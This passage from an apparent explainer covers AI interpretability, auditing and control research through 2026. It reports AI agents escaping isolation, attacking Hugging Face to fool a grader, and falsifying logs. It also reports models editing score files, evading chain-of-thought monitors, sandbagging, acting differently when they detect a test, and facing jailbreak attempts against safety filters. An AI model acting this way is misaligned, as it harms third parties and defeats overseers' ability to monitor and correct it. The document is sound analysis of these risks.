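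However, the label on a steering vector can be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent a tool that steered suspect models towards honesty. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent investigated these false confessions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Steering a model through its internals is also not always the best way to change its behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which plain instructions and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. A developer who only wants different behaviour may not need to look inside the model.

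Tracing is more ambitious because researchers try to follow a computation from the question to the answer. They list the features active at each layer, estimate how much each one contributes to later features, and draw the result as a graph. Then they test the graph by changing features inside the model. Amodei's example was a model that gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". If the chain is correct, suppressing "Texas" should disrupt the answer, and replacing it with "California" should produce "Sacramento". A trace that passes such tests explains only one answer to one question. Orgad and colleagues complain that many such studies cover only a single next word, whereas people use models to write whole documents, and that results from small models and simple tasks may not hold for larger models and harder tasks.

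### The audit of a model with a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a well-known test of whether auditors can find a problem that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs by predicting what human raters would prefer. Reward models have biases, and a model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a model to make exploiting these biases its objective, then to conceal this when questioned. They gave the model to four teams that had various auditing tools but did not know the objective. Three of the teams found it.

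Four teams are far too few to show how often such an audit would succeed. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true rate, and the teams probably weren't equally skilled. The game also used only one model, which did have the problem auditors were looking for, so it could not measure how often auditors report a problem in a model that doesn't have one.

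Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues later ran a game that did include innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), an auditor correctly told three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. The auditor read records of the models' behaviour but did not look at their activations, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

People cannot replay the hidden-objective game once they know the answer, and Anthropic says that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results is "near-impossible". Its researchers therefore had AI agents play instead, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). An agent could chat with the suspect model, search that model's training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the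 model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this.

A single agent working under realistic conditions found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. By repeating the game, they also found that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. An outside auditor would usually have access to neither. The researchers developed and tested their agents on the same game, so the 42% may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

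The UK AI Security Institute ran a different auditing game in 2025, on models that deliberately underperform in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those models. This is a reason to want access to the models' internals, though that might not have been enough either.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench, from February 2026, is the most informative test so far because it is large enough to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations on AI safety, and another expresses scepticism whenever someone raises a specific law regulating AI. The researchers used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model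 not to confess, which made 56 models.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 interrogated each model and submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was correct. The agent did this 16 times for each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A helper model wrote many different openings of raw text, without chat formatting, and the suspect model continued them. This can bring out material that a model hides when it answers as an assistant.

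Tools that read activations did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to an average of 46.9% with interpretability tools. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with some behaviours. One version of the model was sceptical of AI laws, and the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder surfaced features related to AI governance, which led the agent to press the model on policy. Two of the methods that work from outside the model found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

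The benchmark also showed that an investigating agent can have useful evidence about a model and fail to understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have caught it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

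Most of the people who ran the study work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has invested a good deal in interpretability, so their modest verdict on its tools deserves extra weight. The result could still understate what the tools can do, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a more capable agent might do better. It could also overstate it, because implanting a narrow behaviour through brief extra training leaves traces that may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training.

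### The words inside Claude that it does not write

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a method they call the Jacobian lens. It turns the activations at a given point into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later, whether or not it ever does. The calculation has three steps:

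- For a given layer, work out how a tiny change in the activations there would change the activations at the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later one. This is a table of derivatives, ∂h_final/∂h.
- Average that table over many positions and a thousand different prompts, to get J. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt and leaves the model's general disposition.
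- Multiply the activations by J, and convert the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary using the model's own final step: softmax(W · norm(Jh)). W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions.

Researchers take the words at the top of the list as the reading. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the reading partway through Claude's processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They also asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When they replaced the pattern for "France"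 with the one for "China" in each case, the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

These swaps are good evidence because the researchers changed a word inside the model and the answer changed as the explanation predicts, which shows more than observing that the word was present. They also found limits to the explanation. With a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude name the wrong language and choose Victor Hugo over García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but when Claude simply continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the activity inside the network. When the researchers deleted them, Claude still spoke fluently and could answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. So the lens covers only a small part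 of the computation, but it is the part that matters most for deliberate reasoning.

Anthropic also tried the lens on the blackmail scenario that Salvaggio had criticised as contrived. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatens blackmail in it. Before the model had written anything, the reading contained "fake" and "fictional". The researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, ran the scenario again, and the model did sometimes threaten blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. (Switching off patterns could also have disturbed the network in some other way, so "may" is the right word.)

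The same account describes a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that held the score. The reading showed "realistic" over the sentence in which the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the data look plausible. That is reasonable, but single words are open to interpretation, and someone who already knows that the model is cheating will easily find guilt in an ambiguous one. Another of Anthropic's tests is more convincing because it has a comparison. A model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its response to an ordinary coding request, and the unmodified model showed no such words.

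Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. It mainly detects concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The team has released code, and an outside author has reproduced a small example on an open model in Hugging Face's *J-Space*. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Orgad and colleagues see this as a problem across the field, because most interpretability methods need the weights and the models that raise the most safety concerns are often proprietary.

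A method like this could show whether the chatbot detected the danger to the warfarin patient, which testing from outside cannot. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a message from a user who mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising it, and the words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the reading while the model was still processing the message. If an engineer found such words in the chatbot's activations just before it approved the ibuprofen, the model had detected the danger and something later in the computation overrode it. If they were missing, the model may have lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it, which calls for a different correction.

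### Interpretability in safety reports and investigations

Developers now use these methods on models they sell. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while doing so, that the actions were transgressive. This matters for deciding how to respond, because an engineer would treat a model that misjudges what it has permission to do differently from one that represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway.

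By December 2026 such work had changed the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had shifted towards research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the need to investigate incidents in which Claude had attacked real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was computing when it acted.

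Lindsey attributes the shift mostly to demand, since partial methods had become useful enough that people working on safety needed them at once. One can also read it as a retreat, because the team that pursued complete explanation most prominently now puts most of its effort elsewhere.

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research rewards new methods, and that researchers seldom ask whether a finding changes anyone's decision. Reviewers for a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not practical enough. Orgad and colleagues also write that alignment still depends mainly on further training and the choice of data, and that targeted repairs to a model's internals are not yet fully practical. Telling a legislator that interpretability makes today's models safe would be at least as inaccurate as saying it reveals nothing.

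### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words already there, so when a problem is too hard for the network to solve in one go, some of the work has to pass through the text, where a person or another model can read it. Reading this text is far easier than interpreting activations. Investigators read this kind of text after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

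But a model can also compute things that it never writes down. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude copied out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven", though none of the arithmetic appeared in the output. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some verdicts in that safety report are more confident than its methods warrant, because monitoring a model's written text misses any reasoning that isn't written down.

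In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* disclosed that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones that gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. The system card describes the decrease as "substantial", in a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

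Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding a code in innocent-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, so the results show that Astra can evade monitoring but are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

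How much written reasoning reveals depends partly on developers' decisions. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) covers the reaction to OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers", a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so the network can do more work before it writes each word. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

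Anthropic has seen a similar trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and sees this as a reason to improve tools that read activations directly. People's knowledge of AI models can therefore shrink as well as grow. An adviser who relied in 2025 on investigators being able to read a model's reasoning would need to check whether they still can for the model in question.

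### Finding a problem, explaining a behaviour, and proving that no problem exists

People who disagree about whether researchers "understand" AI models often mean different things by the word. One meaning is being able to find a specific problem, such as a concealed objective or a falsified score. Researchers have done this repeatedly. It is also the easiest kind of result to trust, because other people can test the model directly for the suspected fault, whatever tool first suggested it.

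Explaining one behaviour is harder. A good explanation identifies the internal step that produced the behaviour and lets researchers predict what will happen when they alter that step. The spider and ant example meets this standard for one step in a short chain. Nobody has tried to produce such an explanation for most of what a frontier model does. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. It is unclear how anyone would measure that share, but its order of magnitude helps put the successes in perspective.

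Nobody has proved that a large model contains no dangerous behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the Hindustan Times a deliberately silly example of the difficulty, in which a unit that detects pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. Labelling every unit correctly would therefore not be enough, because the danger could lie in a combination, and the number of combinations is astronomically large. Testing every input is no easier, because a vocabulary of 50,000 entries allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 entries each.

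An audit that finds nothing can still be informative if people know how often such audits miss faults. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the auditors would detect it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 4.5%. If the model resembles the hardest ones in AuditBench, on which the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%. The official cannot tell which figure applies without knowing how the fault arose, and nobody knows that beforehand unless the fault was planted.

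## How well can developers predict and change what a model does?

Developers change a model's behaviour mostly by training it further, putting filters around it and testing it from outside, none of which involves studying its internals. The strong version of the claim that AI is "uncontrollable" is that none of these methods changes behaviour dependably. People can check that by measuring a model's behaviour before and after developers use them.

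### How training on feedback works

Feedback training usually starts with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, they might prefer answer A, which warns of bleeding, to answer B, which says yes. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Its predicted chance that raters will prefer A is

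P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ again turns a number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted chance is 88%. The penalty for each comparison is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the raters' actual choice. Here that is 0.13 if they chose A and 2.13 if they chose B.

The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the chatbot's weights to raise

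average score − β × (drift from the original model)

This is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score. The second term limits how far the chatbot can move towards odd text that scores well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like it, and β sets how strict that limit is.

Raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI feedback, in which another model compares the responses, often using written principles. For tasks such as programming, an automatic check can score the output, for instance by running the code.

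None of these scores is exactly what the developer wants, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits the difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Feedback training reliably changes what a model does, but sometimes in ways nobody intended.

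### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that its user or developer would want, for example by failing a task on purpose and then claiming to have done its best. The researchers wrote a short set of principles against such behaviour and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting.

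They then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material and covered more than 180 scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Because the scenarios were new to the models, the result suggests that training can teach a model more than the answers to its training questions.

It did not remove the behaviour, and some of the remaining failures were serious. The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so 0.4% is not an estimate of how often o3 deceived people in ordinary use.

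The more awkward finding was that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited the reasoning to remove this suspicion, and rarer when they strengthened it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested produced part of the improvement. Nobody knows how large that part is, so the thirtyfold figure is best read as the effect in tests of this kind on two models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

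### Filters against dangerous requests

Developers can also block a model's worst outputs without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is harmful and what is allowed, and had a model use it to generate many example requests and replies. They trained two classifiers on these examples and a large pool of harmless text. One screens what the user types, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

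The researchers worried most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They invited outsiders to look for one in an early version of the system. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found a method that drew full answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a lighter one and tested it with 10,000 artificially generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took about 24% more computing power.

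In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the filters online and invited anyone to break it. Within about a week four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters made attacks much harder, but determined attackers still got through.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had learned to disguise harmful answers so that they looked harmless on their own. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system also uses probes on the model's activations, so interpretability plays some part in it. The researchers reported that the system refused about 0.05% of real traffic, and they listed resistance to disguised answers among the things still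 to improve.

These filters suit topics that a developer can define in advance. The maker of the chatbot that approved ibuprofen could train one on drug interactions, but the filter would have to recognise false answers, which is harder than recognising forbidden ones.

### AI agents that search for the training method

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that gave AI agents the job of choosing training methods, which had been slow work for people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and claims that a source does not support. For each fault, they chose a small open model that showed it and had five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to correct it. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received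 a score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.70 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and none on the other gives √(0.9 × 0) = 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark.

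The best methods improved the models on all ten faults. For each fault, they also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. They mostly improved results in audits too, where another model invented new scenarios over several turns of conversation. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

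The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

All ten corrected models also scored lower on following instructions, which the headline leaves out. For five of them, including the one trained against deception, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability, but its tests were small, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Each drop in the instruction scores was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Someone who wanted the more honest model would have to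 decide whether to accept one that followed instructions less well.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced this score, so the score is weaker evidence than the small models' results on unseen benchmarks.

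An agent that searches for a high score may cheat to get it. Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and in most of these cases the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor that confirmed the cases ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed others.

The study's biggest limitation is that the agents could work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first problem for future work. They also did not test whether the corrections last after extensive training on other tasks.

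### What 10,000 tests without a failure show

Testing a model from the outside can show how often a behaviour occurs, which conditions make it more common and whether a change reduced it, without a theory of the model's internals. It can set an upper limit on how common a behaviour is, but it cannot show that the behaviour never occurs.

Suppose the chatbot's maker puts 10,000 questions about drug interactions to it and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants the largest p that could plausibly have produced such a clean result, and by convention "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%. So

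(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

This is a strong result, but it is still compatible with anywhere from zero to 300 dangerous answers in a million uses. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the upper limit to about 470 in a million. To lower it to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Benchmarks are usually far smaller. Those that Chen and colleagues used averaged about 200 test examples each, and a perfect score on 200 examples is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5%.

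The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the pharmacist or model grading the answers misses half of the dangerous ones, the ceiling doubles to 0.06%. The ceiling also doesn't apply to people trying to make the system fail, because they don't pick their questions at random. For them, the hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's classifiers are a better measure than any percentage.

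### When the tests stop being representative

The rule of three holds only if the tests are representative, meaning they resemble a random draw from real use. Representative tests are difficult to write for a chatbot, even when the model does nothing to make it harder. The developer may have written its 10,000 questions as single, tidy English sentences, while the man with the sore knee mentioned his warfarin eleven messages before his question and misspelled it.

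Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 10,000 questions as tests and always answers those carefully. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves with real patients, so the ceiling on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million. If it recognises all 10,000, the clean results put no ceiling on its failure rate in real use. The tester usually has no reliable way of knowing how many questions the model recognised.

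To address this, researchers can search a model's written reasoning or its activations for signs that it suspects a test, although a suspicion may not show up in either. They can build tests from real work. They can also avoid any training method that makes models more aware of being tested, as Chen and colleagues did with their larger models. Nobody has measured well how much these steps reduce the problem.

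Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to whether the model suspects it is being tested. In September 2026, two tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave opposite impressions. OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute noted that the model may sometimes have known it was in a simulation.

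Both results can be correct. An office worker who wants help with code should probably give more weight to the first, and a company that plans to let the model act on its network with few restrictions should give more weight to the second. Each figure depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so a policy paper that quotes one should state those conditions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

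The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the strongest evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and it had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, where they gained access to production systems and copied private code. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

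Nobody told the agents to do this. Many had been given tasks that may have had no solution, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to find the board and join in. Over 90% of those active on the board during the main attack took part in it. A few refused, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

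OpenAI lost control of the agents, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and did not stop the attack. It subsided on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended, apparently for some unrelated reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until one of the company's alerts led to an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

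OpenAI also failed to use information it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Staff had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the same kind of test, and, according to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the message board meant. These mistakes had little to do with how hard neural networks are to understand.

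OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting these tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. If that result holds up, it contradicts the idea that nothing developers do has a dependable effect. But the number of agents that misbehave also depends on how many are running. If safeguards cut the rate from 10% to 0.1%, about 20 agents in a run of 20,000 would still misbehave.

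OpenAI also says that its monitors of written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is about the monitoring system in place by late August, after OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident, so it is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat of the July incident than that it would catch a new kind of incident.

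### What investigators reconstructed from the records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explained much of the attack afterwards in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which would have been impossible if AI were unknowable. Two of them work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, with about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of the message board.

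The three investigators established which agent started the board, when others joined, how the agents divided the work and roughly when each stage of the attack began. To check their coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

They also found a motive that would have been hard to guess from the damage. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automatic grader would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

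That account depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Relying on it is reasonable here because the agents openly described plans that any reader would condemn, but it would be riskier with a model that controls its written reasoning better.

About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified to make one action look like another. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report states that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but they appear to conflict, and anyone who plans to use logs to assign responsibility will need to know which is right.

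Another weakness is that the investigators sifted the records using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators did not ask how training had produced the behaviour because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave that out. Current knowledge of it comes from OpenAI's own review of millions of earlier runs. The company found that as the model mainly responsible was trained, agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways and probed the limits of their environment more often. Some earned high scores this way, so training reinforced the habit. Unauthorised messages between agents were about as frequent at the end of training as at the start, but serious ones, such as those sharing data,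 rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training the models to work in teams.

This explanation is plausible and supported by data, though OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". The trend during training shows that the behaviour was growing and that the scores rewarded it. To show that the rewards caused the attack, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without them and see whether the behaviour disappeared, which would be very expensive for a model of that size. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether their remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

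Anthropic had less success tracing the causes of its own incidents, in which Claude had attacked real systems. It could not identify a single root cause. It found that one contributing pattern, biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and it hypothesizes that changes in training explain the decline. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives a model a security task with no permitted solution, a situation similar to the one OpenAI's agents were in.

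### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. It sometimes failed to accurately report what it had done, and sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

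In this case, the developer found a fault before release and acted on it, at some commercial cost. The tests checked whether the model stayed within its permissions and accurately reported what had happened. They did not require anyone to explain the model's weights.

The same case shows how imprecise training is. OpenAI had presented the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than the model before it, but the next version was less well aligned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* partly explains why. The new model was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI had also named persistence as one of the causes of the July attack. Developers could change the model in a chosen way and measure the harm that came with the change, but they had not yet found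 a way to avoid that harm. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the underlying base model for later versions, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the test results, and catching one fault doesn't show which faults the tests miss. The model behind the July attack would not have faced a release decision, since OpenAI never planned to release it. The damage happened during testing, so a check before release can come too late.

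OpenAI's detection during training seems to have become faster. On 20 September another research model got limited access to the internet while in training. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, whereas the alert that led to the discovery of the main attack in July came eight days after it. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had written that it expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either this alert did not count as one of the most severe, or the company missed its target by a wide margin.

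OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research meanwhile published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. The review had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

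## Does the state of alignment research justify banning advanced AI?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, and OpenAI could not have ruled this out beforehand. Some people conclude from such cases that governments should ban the most advanced AI. They rely on two arguments that need different evidence.

The argument from insufficiency is that present methods cannot assure the safety of systems smarter than the people overseeing them, that a failure might be irreversible, and that development should therefore stop until the methods are good enough. The argument from impossibility is that advanced AI is by nature unexplainable and uncontrollable, so the methods will never be good enough. People who accept the first argument have reason to want much more alignment research, but the second leaves little reason to fund it.

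### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, but they do not think alignment is unsolvable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within months.

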